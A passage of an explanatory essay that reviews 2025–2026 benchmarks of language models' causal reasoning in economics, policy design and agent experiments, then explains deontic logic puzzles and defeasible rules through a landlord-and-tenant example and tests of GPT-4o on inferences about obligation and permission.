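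### Keeping the old answer in a new context

Economists often find that an effect depends on its setting. For example, raising the rent to 1,500 drives a tenant out if similar flats nearby cost 1,000, but he will probably stay if every other flat in town costs 1,600. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take this dependence into account.

They started with working papers from 1991 to 2025 that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and extracted pairs of a treatment (what changed) and an outcome (what it may have affected), and the researchers kept the pairs that turned up in at least two of the three readings. Each pair then got a sign by majority vote:

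- "+" for a statistically significant increase in the outcome
- "−" for a significant decrease
- "None" for no significant effect
- "Mixed" for effects that differ between groups or between equally central results

The program also wrote a short description of the context, such as the country, period and population, and adjusted it when a result applied more narrowly than the paper as a whole. Three other models then scored every item for quality. This filter removed 27.3% of the items and left 10,490 from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the sampled items that had passed the filter, so perhaps one in eight of the remaining items has some defect.

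The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a context, a treatment and an outcome, and predicts the sign of the effect that a study reported. For example, it might have to predict the effect of raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession. In the second task, the model also sees the finding of a related study from another setting. It might learn that a higher subsidy increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, and then have to predict the effect in a subsidised American insurance exchange. The third task is the same, except that the sign reported for the related study has been secretly replaced with a wrong one.

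The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 19 models, from the October 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Task 1, economics | Task 1, finance | Task 2, all pairs | Task 2, signs differ | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 83.1 | 90.6 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
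| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5 | 69.0 | 79.5 | 39.5 | 70.8 |

In the second task, both studies found the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs, so a program that always copied the first study's sign would score 70%. On the other 124 pairs, the 19 models averaged 55.81% without the first study and 44.27% with it, a drop of 11.54 points. In most of the extra errors, the models repeated the first study's sign. Unrelated studies lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the drop.

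Relying on a related study is sensible because it usually points to the right answer. It will sometimes mislead, and the 124 pairs are by definition the cases where it does. Someone who weighed the first study well should still gain more accuracy on the matching pairs than they lose on the others. The models gained 4.4 points on the matching pairs, but their overall accuracy fell slightly, by 0.36 points, so the extra evidence did not help them on average.

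This fault differs from parroting because the models copied the sign from the prompt, not from their training text. They may be parroting to some extent as well. Even without the first study, they did much worse on the 124 pairs than on the rest, where they averaged 83.32%, perhaps because they tend to predict the usual direction of an effect. They also rarely predicted that a study would find no effect, and got only about 19% of the "None" cases right.

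People find these questions hard too. Three economists answered ten questions per task and got 47.2% right where the signs differed, against 36.3% for the proprietary models on the same questions. With a false sign in the prompt, the economists got 23.3% right, less than half the models' average. Both comparisons use tiny samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, so the weakness was not universal even among models from early 2026. Lee and colleagues tested no models from the autumn.

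### Ideology and predicted effects

Much of the same team then looked for a political slant in these predictions. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) call an effect "contested" if supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect it to have different signs. For example, a market-oriented economist expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while an intervention-oriented one may expect employment not to fall.

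Four language models, which did not see the studies' results, decided by majority vote which sign each side would expect. Of the 10,490 items, 1,056 were contested. The published finding matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, the intervention side's in 507 and the market side's in 371. Two economics professors checked 126 classifications and accepted 93.6% and 98.35% of them.

The researchers then tested 20 models, and those they name date from early 2026 or earlier. All 20 did worse on contested items, with the proprietary models averaging 60.8% on these and 74.5% on the rest. Accuracy also depended on which side the finding supported. When it supported the intervention side, proprietary models were 8.5 points more accurate and open models 14.2 points. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, and almost absent in trade, at 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were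 slightly more accurate when the finding supported the other side, by 0.9 and 3.3 points.

When the researchers matched items by topic and difficulty, the average gap across all 20 models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so harder market-side items probably explain little of it.

It is less clear that ideology is the cause. The intervention side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases, and when the models predicted one of the two expected signs, it was the intervention side's 59.5% of the time. Overall, their predictions were therefore only slightly more favourable to intervention than the published findings. A model with no political leaning would also do better on the intervention side if it picked the more common answer whenever it was unsure. Whatever the cause, someone who asks such a model whether a new law will help tenants may be more likely to get a correct answer if the law works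 than if it backfires.

### Designing a study

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out how to measure the effects of real policies. It used 744 published studies. For each study, the model received the policy, its background and the research aim, but no data or causal graph. The model then had to choose a method, say what to measure and whom to compare, and state the assumptions under which the comparison would be valid.

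One common method is difference-in-differences. To find out whether a ban on evictions in winter raises rents, we could compare the change in rents in a city that introduced the ban with the change over the same period in a city that didn't. This works only if rents in the two cities would otherwise have moved in parallel.

An automatic grader scored each proposal against the published design on a scale from 0 to 1. On 74 papers from 2025, held out so that models were less likely to have read them, GPT-5.1 scored 0.578, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.544, Claude Sonnet 4 0.539 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.497. GPT-5.1 picked the right method 49.3% of the time, less often than a program that always proposed difference-in-differences, which would have been right 57% of the time because 42 of the 74 papers used that method.

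The overall scores are harder to interpret, because a design can differ from the published one and still be good. All of these models also date from 2025. Part of the weakness lay in how people used the model, since Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665 by dividing the work among several copies, including one that ran the analysis on simulated data and another that criticised the results.

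### Physical prediction and planning

Results for the physical world are similar, including for a newer model. *Causal-Plan-Bench*, from *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), tests planning in physical environments with 12 kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.04, GPT-5.6 Sol 36.99 and the open model Kimi K2.5 33.66, while expert answers scored 86.97. The models were better at recognising the state of a scene than at following how an action would change it. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on causal examples scored highest of the models, at 45.28, but it may have had an advantage because the same researchers designed the test.

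*CCRV-Bench* (September 2026), a test of causal reasoning about images, found a similar difference. Models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were fairly steady at identifying causal structure visible in a picture, but less reliable at using it to predict something unseen. Letting models experiment doesn't necessarily help either. In *PhysMent* (September 2026), seven frontier models could run trials in a physics simulator, and none scored above 67% overall. Allowing more rounds of trials did not reliably improve the scores.

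### Gathering evidence and acting on it

An agent, meaning a language model that takes actions and sees their results, often has to discover causes for itself. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as ACED-Bench, gives agents simulated systems to repair. In one, a greenhouse has become less productive. The agent can run up to 15 experiments, measuring the greenhouse or changing any of about 25 controls, and must then recommend a fix.

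The controls have realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. Each system also contains a trap for anyone who relies on correlations. In some, a control improves the reported outcome but not the real one, just as holding a warm cup against a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

The benchmark accepts an answer if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent also explains the mechanism correctly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. If we ignore the explanation, GPT-6 Astra averaged 53% over three runs. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them scored 51%.

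Chen and colleagues also found that the two GPT-6 models tried the right controls in the right direction in about 90% of their attempts, but only about half of the attempts reached a working dose or combination. Agents of all kinds, once they had run a working fix, recommended it 95% of the time. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. Memory was part of the problem, because the agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

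The agents did far better when they didn't have to frame the question themselves. In the other part of the benchmark, they again requested data, but used it to answer set questions about causes and effects and to choose between options. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with its best setup, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could repair almost nothing, scored 90%. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 77%, so a single score for "causal reasoning" would hide how differently the models did on the two parts.

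In *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026), Liu, Peng and colleagues found a similar gap with 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome in newly generated systems whose variables were named with random strings, so they could not repeat answers from their training text. The example of the flat shows why this is difficult. The heating H affects the vacancy V only through the temperature T, so an agent that varied H alone would see V change and might wrongly list H as a direct cause. To avoid this mistake, it would have to hold T fixed while varying H.

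A mid-range commercial model identified the correct structure in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers supplied data from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when they supplied the same amount of poorly controlled data. When the agents chose their own experiments, they rarely ran controlled ones. In systems with linear equations, they did so only at the largest budget, in 15% of attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the errors they could trace in these systems to experimental design. That label seems too narrow, because in many of the failures where the agent had stored observational data, the data would have been enough, but the agent never made the right comparison.

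The result of 14 out of 15 is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only repeat causal claims. An agent working for the landlord would be well placed if somebody gave it equations describing the flat and a way to run them, but less so if it had to find out for itself why the flat was cold.

Of the set decisions in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the hardest required the agent to improve one outcome without harming another. Even these were purely causal problems, because the task stated which outcome to protect.

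## The logic of obligation, permission, exception and breach

A question about causes can have an answer key, such as the output of a program or a published finding. For a question about permissibility, the key has to come from norms and facts together. Someone who reasons correctly about permissibility starts from stated norms and a description of the situation, and draws the conclusions about duties, prohibitions and permissions that the two support, and no others. Deontic logicians try to work out exactly which conclusions those are.

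A logic of obligation must handle three features of the flat example. The landlord can break any of her duties, rules 2 and 3 are exceptions to rule 1 (a landlord must not exclude a tenant), and her duty to restore a tenant's access arises only after a breach. The textbook logic can represent a broken duty, but it has trouble with exceptions and with duties to repair a breach, so logicians have built other systems to handle them.

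### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable if everything the norms require is true in it. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, permissible if true in at least one, and forbidden if true in none.

If we consider only whether the tenant can get into the flat and whether the heating is on, there are four possible worlds. In winter, rules 1 and 4 leave one acceptable world, where he can get in and the heating is on, so both are obligatory. If we also consider whether the hall is green or white, there are eight possible worlds, and two are acceptable, one for each colour. A green hall is therefore permissible but not obligatory.

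The actual world need not be acceptable. If the landlord has cut the heating, it is off in the actual world but on in every acceptable world, so she has a duty to keep it on and is breaking it. The definition of P(p) as "not O(not p)" also fits, because if p is true in at least one acceptable world, then "not p" isn't true in all of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic builds the system by adding three principles to ordinary logic. The arrow means "if … then":

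- Conditionals: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If "q whenever p" is obligatory and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- No conflict: O(p) → not O(not p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Logical truths: if p is a logical truth, then so is O(p).

The principle that every logical truth is obligatory implies that it is obligatory for the heating to be either on or off. Logicians accept the principle because it places the system in a family whose mathematics they already know well, though few defend this result as a claim about anyone's duties.

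The no-conflict axiom follows from the assumption that there is always at least one acceptable world. If the heating had to be on and also had to be off, it would be both on and off in that world, which is impossible. But people do seem to have conflicting duties. The landlord might promise the tenant that he can stay until April and promise her daughter the flat from March. Saying that she ought to keep both promises but cannot keep both is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, at least if "cannot" means that there is no possible world in which she keeps both.

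The axiom also supports a traditional diagram known as the deontic square:

| Duty to do it | Duty not to do it |
|---|---|
| O(p): obligatory | O(not p): forbidden |
| P(p): permissible | P(not p): omissible |

Diagonally opposite entries contradict each other by definition, so p is either forbidden or permissible, but not both. The other relations depend on the no-conflict axiom. Given this axiom, "obligatory" and "forbidden" exclude each other, and each implies the entry below it. If duties could conflict, keeping the heating on might be obligatory without being permissible. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* turns such relations into test questions, such as whether "You may answer" follows from "You must answer".

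### Post the letter or burn it

The principles together yield a rule called inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q). The rule follows because p → q is a logical truth whenever p logically implies q, so O(p → q) is one too, and the principle about conditionals gives O(p) → O(q).

In 1941 the Danish jurist Alf Ross pointed out an odd consequence:

1. You must post the letter.
2. If you post the letter, then you post it or burn it.
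3. So you must post the letter or burn it.

Someone who burns the letter has fulfilled the duty in line 3, and could claim to have done at least one thing right.

One common reply is that line 3 is true but misleading, because someone who knew you had to post the letter wouldn't tell you only that you had to post it or burn it. Burning it is still forbidden, since you can't post a letter you have burnt. This reply seems right about what is true, but it is less reassuring when a machine derives duties and then acts on them one at a time, because a program that kept only line 3 would treat burning the letter as an acceptable way to do its duty.

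Arthur Prior raised a related puzzle in 1958 that is harder to explain away. Suppose the landlord has locked out a tenant and ought to let him back in. If we write this as "It ought to be that she has locked him out and lets him back in", inheritance implies that she ought to have locked him out, which is false. Some logicians reply that the duty should be written as a conditional, "If she has locked him out, she ought to let him back in." But standard deontic logic has even more trouble with conditional duties, as Chisholm's puzzle below shows.

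Robaldo and Liga, in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, object to inheritance because penalties do not carry over to logically weaker obligations. If John must pay £100 in cash, inheritance gives him a second duty to pay £100 by any means. The law may set a penalty for breaking the first duty, but it sets none for the second. Inheritance also gives him duties to pay at least £50, at least £49, and so on. If he pays nothing, he breaks them all, and a program that penalised every breach would punish him many times for one unpaid debt.

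Robaldo and Liga therefore extend a duty only to equivalent actions, and apply the penalty once. For example, paying €118 is equivalent to paying £100 if the creditor accepts euros at that rate. Their argument assumes that every obligation has a penalty, even if a judge still has to decide what it is, and that an obligation without one is ineffective. But a duty to answer a tenant's letters could be real even if nobody was ever penalised for breaking it. Whether or not the assumption holds, anyone who counts breaches, either to set a fine or to compare two AI systems, needs a list of the duties that the norms themselves impose, without everything that follows from those duties.

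### An apple or a banana

A listener normally takes "You may eat an apple or a banana" to mean that he may eat whichever he likes. This does not follow in standard deontic logic, where the sentence is true if he eats an apple or a banana in at least one acceptable world, even if he eats no apple in any acceptable world.

An obvious remedy is to add the missing inference as a new principle, P(p or q) → (P(p) and P(q)), known as free choice permission. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, set out a four-line argument against doing this. Here it is with the landlord:

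1. If she paints the hall, then she paints the hall or locks the tenant out.
2. So if she may paint the hall, she may paint the hall or lock the tenant out. (This is inheritance, which holds for permission too.)
3. So if she may paint the hall, she may paint the hall and she may lock the tenant out. (This is the new principle.)
4. So if she may paint the hall, she may lock the tenant out.

The argument works for any two actions. If anything at all were permissible, everything would be, and nothing would be obligatory.

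Governatori and Rotolo respond by giving up inheritance for this kind of permission. They also doubt that free choice holds without exception. In one of their examples, etiquette allows a dinner guest to eat or to talk but forbids talking while eating, so a guest who is eating is no longer free to talk. They instead propose a guarded principle that gives permission only for the options that no norm forbids. If a lease allows a tenant to keep a cat or a dog, and the building's rules forbid dogs, the tenant may keep a cat.

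Negative sentences with "or" raise a further problem. Goldstein (2019) notes in *Free choice and homogeneity* that "Mary can't have soup or salad" rules out both. If "Mary can have soup or salad" just meant that she can have soup and can have salad, denying it would only mean that at least one of them is not allowed. Some linguists therefore explain free choice by how people use such sentences in conversation, and others revise the meaning of the words. *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* takes the second approach and offers a single account of "may", "ought" and "or" that addresses both this puzzle and Ross's.

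Standard deontic logic is therefore not always a good answer key for testing language models. A model that infers "You may eat an apple" departs from the logic but interprets the English correctly.

### Weak and strong permission

The guarded principle needs a notion of permission other than "not forbidden", because under that definition it only means that options that are not forbidden are not forbidden.

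Logicians therefore distinguish two kinds of permission. An action is weakly permitted if the norms do not prohibit it, and strongly permitted if a norm expressly allows it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) reports that most researchers think both notions make sense. The landlord has only weak permission to take out the windows, but she has strong permission to raise the rent after 60 days' notice because rule 5 expressly allows it.

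Strong permissions matter most as exceptions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a sign at a building site that bars everyone except authorised personnel. The sign prohibits entry in general, but an engineer may enter because it makes an exception for her. A strong permission can also protect an action against a later prohibition, whereas a weak one disappears when someone adds a rule against the action.

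The distinction also helps where no law covers a practice. Before any law dealt with websites that store people's searches, a lawyer could truthfully have called the practice "not prohibited", but no legislature had decided to allow it. Standard deontic logic has no separate category for such cases because it counts everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional.

An AI agent that acts on weak permissions will treat anything its rule-writers forgot to forbid as permitted, such as removing the windows. An agent that requires strong permissions is safer but much less useful, since it would have to ask before painting the hall if no rule explicitly allowed it.

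### The landlord who has already changed the locks

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known puzzle about broken duties in 1963. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. We can restate it with the landlord, who changed the locks herself on Monday, and two extra rules about locksmiths:

1. The landlord ought not to change the locks.
2. It ought to be that if she does not change the locks, she does not send a locksmith. (He would disturb the tenant for nothing.)
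3. If she changes the locks, she ought to send a locksmith to put the old lock back.
4. She changes the locks.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because another duty has been broken. With l for "she changes the locks" and s for "she sends a locksmith", the obvious translation is:

1. O(not l)
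2. O(not l → not s)
3. l → O(s)
4. l

A contradiction follows in a few steps:

- By the principle about conditionals, line 2 gives O(not l) → O(not s).
- Together with line 1, this gives O(not s), so she ought not to send a locksmith.
- Lines 3 and 4 give O(s), so she ought to send one.
- By the no-conflict axiom, O(s) and O(not s) cannot both be true.

The translation may be at fault, since O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only the "then" part in line 3. We could make them match by writing line 3 as O(l → s). But in this logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, and she changes the locks in none of the acceptable worlds, so O(l → s) follows from line 1 alone. So does O(l → f), where f is "she throws the tenant's furniture into the street". If we instead rewrite line 2 as "not l → O(not s)", it follows from line 4, which makes its "if" part false. Either way,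 one line follows from another, although the original sentences are independent.

Giving up the no-conflict axiom does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that we could still derive both O(s) and O(not s), and that the remaining principles would then make everything obligatory. We could also derive O(not l and s), a duty to leave the locks alone and send a locksmith to put the old lock back.

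The problem arises because the logic divides worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The landlord leaves the locks alone in every acceptable world, so those worlds don't show what she should do after changing the locks. The logic cannot express that letting the tenant back in after an hour is better than leaving him outside all winter.

In 1969 the philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed ranking the worlds from better to worse. A conditional duty O(s | l), read "given l, s is obligatory", is true if s is true in all the best worlds where l is true. In the best worlds where the landlord has changed the locks, she sends a locksmith, so line 3 is true and no contradiction arises.

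We still need to know when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. There are two candidates:

- Factual detachment: if p is true and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory.
- Deontic detachment: if p is obligatory and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory.

Using both deontic and factual detachment without restriction brings the contradiction back. By deontic detachment, the landlord ought not to send a locksmith, because she ought not to have changed the locks, but by factual detachment she ought to send one, because she did change them.

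Factual detachment alone has its own problem, which James Forrester illustrated in 1984. If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Doe is going to kill her. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently, although he could still leave her alone. Some logicians therefore allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more.

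That restriction handles the landlord example well. On Sunday, when she is only planning the lockout, she has a duty to leave the locks alone, and her plan does not create a duty to send a locksmith. By Tuesday she can no longer avoid Monday's lockout, so she ought to send one.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguished two kinds of duty instead. On their account, the landlord *ideally* ought to leave the locks alone and send nobody, but she *actually* ought to send a locksmith. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the duties differ only in when they apply. The objection seems right in the landlord's case, where the dates explain the difference.

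### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic starts from rules instead of possible worlds. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion normally follows but that something else can defeat it. A set of norms in this logic has the following parts:

- **Facts** describe the case, for example that a court has ordered the tenant out.
- **Strict rules**, written with →, have no exceptions. If their premises are true, so is their conclusion.
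- **Defeasible rules**, written with ⇒, can lose to other rules. A small O or P after the arrow shows whether they create a duty or a permission.
- The **superiority relation** lists which rule wins when two conflict. "r2 > r1" means that r2 beats r1.
- The **repair operator**, written ⊗, chains a duty to its repair. "a ⊗ b" means that a is obligatory and that, if this duty is breached, b becomes obligatory.

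Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules for simplicity, but Waldner and colleagues include them in the version they used for their robot arm.

An Australian credit law shows how the parts fit together. It prohibits credit activities without a licence, and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues write it as two rules, the second of which beats the first:

- r1: ⇒O no credit activity ⊗ pay 2,000 penalty units
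- r2: credit licence ⇒P credit activity

**Under the logic's main test, a conclusion holds if an applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one.** A rule is applicable if all its premises hold. If the conclusion is the repair in a chain, the original duty must also be in force and unfulfilled. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an argument in which someone puts forward a rule and must answer every counterargument, either by showing that its premises fail or by producing a stronger rule, which need not be the one they started with.

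Two permissions never conflict. For example, a landlord can be free both to paint the hall and to leave it alone. A permission conflicts only with a duty to do the opposite, as permission to paint the hall would conflict with a duty to leave it alone.

Standard deontic logic assumes that duties never conflict. In this logic, that can be proved, provided that the facts list no conflicting duties and the ranking of rules has no cycles. Suppose the logic could prove both that the heating must be on and that it must be off. A stronger rule for "off" would have to override each applicable rule for "on", a still stronger rule for "on" would have to override that one, and so on. Because the number of rules is finite, the chain would eventually return to an earlier rule, and the ranking would contain a cycle, contrary to the assumption. The theorem covers only the duties that the logic derives, so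 the norms themselves can still conflict, as two statutes often do.

Ross's inference cannot arise in Governatori and colleagues' version, because a rule's conclusion there is a single statement or a chain, never a disjunction such as "post it or burn it". But Robaldo and Liga point out that some versions let duties carry over through counts-as rules. If a bicycle counts as a vehicle, a duty to buy a bicycle produces a duty to buy a vehicle, and the question of which penalty applies arises again.

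### Running the rules of the flat

In this notation, the landlord's rules look like this:

- s1: locks changed, tenant living there, tenant has no key → tenant excluded
- r1: tenancy ⇒O tenant not excluded ⊗ access restored
- r2: court order ⇒P tenant excluded
- r3: flat abandoned ⇒P tenant excluded
- r4: tenancy, winter ⇒O heating on
- r5: tenancy ⇒O rent not raised
- r6: 60 days' notice given ⇒P rent raised

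The superiority relation is r2 > r1, r3 > r1 and r6 > r5. The old rule 5 is now split into r5 and r6 because it contains both a prohibition and an exception.

In all three runs there is a tenancy, it is winter, the tenant has not abandoned the flat, and the landlord has not given notice of a rent rise.

In this case there is no court order, and the tenant still has access to the flat. Rule r1 is applicable and supports a duty not to exclude him. The opposing rules, r2 and r3, are not applicable because r2 needs a court order and r3 needs an abandoned flat. Excluding him is therefore forbidden. The duty to restore his access does not arise, because the landlord has not breached the duty before it in the chain.

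Adding the fact that the court order has been granted makes r2 applicable. The duty not to exclude the tenant now fails the test, because r2 opposes it and nothing beats r2. The permission to exclude him passes, because r2 supports it and beats r1. The landlord therefore has a strong permission to exclude him, but no duty to do so. Rule r4 is unaffected, so she still has to keep the heating on while the tenancy lasts.

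**Tenant already locked out.** We remove the court order again and add that the landlord has changed the locks and given the tenant no key. The strict rule s1 establishes that he is excluded. As in the first run, r1 is applicable and nothing beats it, so excluding him is forbidden. But the landlord has now breached this duty, so the next item in the chain takes effect and she must restore his access.

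| | No court order | Court order granted | Already locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding the tenant | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden, and breached |
| Restoring his access | No duty | No duty | Obligatory |
| Keeping the heating on | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Raising the rent now | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The third run involves the same kind of breach as Chisholm's puzzle but produces no contradiction. Adding the two rules about the locksmith would not produce one either. "If the tenant is not excluded, send no locksmith" would not apply, because the tenant is excluded, so only the duty to send a locksmith would remain.

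This simple version does not track when things happen. Suppose the landlord locks the tenant out on Monday and gets a court order on Friday. If we enter both facts, r2 overrides r1, and we can no longer derive a breach on Monday. Other versions of the logic avoid this by attaching dates to facts and duties.

The repair operator can also count a breach as a form of compliance. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that pay it with 5% interest, or failing that with 10%. If she pays with 10% interest, they count her as having complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than if she had paid on time. This makes sense for late payment but seems wrong for a lockout, which is an offence in English law even if the landlord lets the tenant back in the next morning. A better encoding would put the duty to restore access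 in a separate rule that applies after a breach. The verdicts in the table would be the same, but restoring access would no longer make the lockout count as compliance.

### Facts, rankings and the meaning of words

The first two runs differ by a single fact, which the logic cannot check. If an assistant misreads a letter and records a court order that doesn't exist, the logic will validly derive a permission that the landlord does not have.

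Leaving out a fact can be just as harmful. Under Governatori and colleagues' definitions, a duty counts as unfulfilled unless the facts show that it was fulfilled. If nobody had recorded in the first run that the tenant still had access, the landlord would have had a duty to restore access that the tenant had never lost. In the version that Waldner and colleagues describe, the repair takes effect only if the facts show a breach. This avoids the mistake but would miss a lockout that nobody had recorded.

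Somebody also has to rank the rules. This is easy for r1 and r2, because the court order is an explicit exception in the original wording. But suppose the boiler leaks gas and a safety rule requires the landlord to turn the heating off, while r4 requires her to keep it on. If nobody has ranked these two rules, neither duty passes the test, so turning the heating off and leaving it on are both weakly permitted. An agent that checked only for prohibitions would conclude that she may leave a leaking boiler running. Lawyers often prefer the more specific or the more recent rule, but those preferences are also norms, and they can conflict with each other.

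The logic treats terms such as "excluded" as mere labels. If one person writes "tenant excluded" in r1 and another writes "tenant locked out" in r2, the rules no longer conflict, and the court order has no effect on the prohibition. Problems like this make translating law into rules by hand slow. Horner and colleagues estimate that an experienced coder can translate four or five pages a day. They also give an example of a faulty translation that lists several situations in which a phone company may close a customer's complaint but omits the general rule against closing one. Under that translation, closing any complaint would be weakly permitted.

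Labels can be consistent and still leave unclear which cases they cover. Rule r3 lets the landlord change the locks only if the tenant has "abandoned" the flat. If he leaves because she has cut off the heating, somebody still has to decide whether that counts as abandoning it.

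## Whether language models infer correctly from obligations and permissions

If a landlord is obliged to keep the heating on, she is permitted to keep it on. This inference is valid in standard deontic logic, and few inferences about norms are simpler. But when researchers gave 60 inferences of this form to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it accepted only 34.

Where GPT-4o's answers differed from the answer key, it may have made logical errors or interpreted the English more accurately than the people who wrote the key. The same doubt arises in all three experiments described below, from 2025 and 2026, and affects how much they show about models' reasoning.

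### From "obligatory" to "permitted"

The 60 inferences come from *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compares reasoning about norms with epistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about what is certain or possible. The two share a structure in which "obligatory" corresponds to "certain" and "permitted" to "possible", so "You must answer, so you may answer" has the same form as "It will certainly rain, so it may rain." If a model gets the epistemic inferences right but the normative ones wrong, its difficulty is specific to norms.

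The normative and epistemic halves of the test share eight patterns of inference, five valid and three invalid. The normative half also has Ross's puzzle about the letter and two inferences about free choice. The researchers used another language model to fill in the patterns, then corrected the results by hand. Some of the content is ordinary, some conflicts with common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some is nonsense ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). This produced 640 normative and 480 epistemic problems. In each, the model being tested has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise.

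The researchers tested five models from 2024 using three kinds of prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's percentage of correct answers. The middle column leaves out the three patterns that have no epistemic counterpart.

| Prompt | Norms, all 11 patterns | Norms, 8 shared patterns | Certainty, 8 shared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 84.2 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| One solved example per pattern | 97.0 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
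| "Let's think step by step" | 85.3 | 85.0 | 91.7 |

Without examples in the prompt, accuracy is almost ten points lower on problems about norms than on problems about certainty, but only about three points lower on the inference patterns they share. Most of the gap comes from the three extra norm patterns, where GPT-4o got 104 of 160 problems right. The answer key for these patterns follows common intuition rather than standard deontic logic. For example, a model is marked wrong if it infers "You must pay your taxes or evade them" from "You must pay your taxes", although this inference is valid in standard deontic logic.

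With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got all 160 right. One of the examples was Ross's own letter, with the answer that the inference does not hold, so the prompt indicated which of two defensible answers the researchers wanted. These three patterns account for 56 of the 82 extra problems that GPT-4o solved with examples, so most of the improvement from 84.2% to 97.0% is not an improvement in reasoning.

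The inference from "obligatory" to "permitted" is one of the shared patterns. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted 56.7% of these inferences, compared with 91.7% of those from "certain" to "possible". It also accepted all 60 inferences from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". This is the contrapositive of the first inference, so either both are valid or neither is, and GPT-4o's answers look inconsistent.

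Part of the explanation is the phrase "You can choose to", one of five the researchers used to express permission. One problem asks whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health." GPT-4o answered that it doesn't, because the premise gives you no choice. That seems right, since someone who can choose to do something can also choose not to. The phrase therefore means that the action is optional, and the answer key is wrong about these problems.

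But the phrase can't explain all of the rejections. GPT-4o rejected 26 of the 60 problems, and the phrase appeared in only about 12 if the five phrases were evenly spread. With examples, GPT-4o rejected 11, and the phrase could explain almost all of those.

Ordinary English usage may also explain some of the other rejections. "You are permitted to leave" suggests that you don't have to, since the speaker could have used a stronger word. Such suggestions tend to disappear in negative sentences, so nobody takes "You are not permitted to litter" to mean that littering might be compulsory. A person who understood "permitted" this way would reject the inference and accept its reverse, just as GPT-4o did. However, "There's a chance that it will rain" similarly suggests that rain isn't certain, yet GPT-4o accepted most of the epistemic inferences, so something about norms seems to have made the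 difference.

GPT-4o's mistakes on another pattern are harder to excuse. "You are not permitted to litter" and "It is mandatory not to litter" mean the same thing on the standard definitions. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted 43 of 60 inferences from the first form to the second. When prompted to think step by step, it accepted only 19, and none of the 20 whose content conflicted with common sense. It accepted 53 of the 60 epistemic counterparts under the same prompt. An agent that made this mistake could agree that a lockout was not permitted but deny that it had a duty to refrain from one.

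Content generally affected accuracy. Without examples, GPT-4o solved 94.0% of the normative problems with ordinary content and 72.3% of those that conflicted with common sense. This is worrying for legal uses, since a binding rule can seem strange to someone who has never encountered it.

### Combining a rule with a fact

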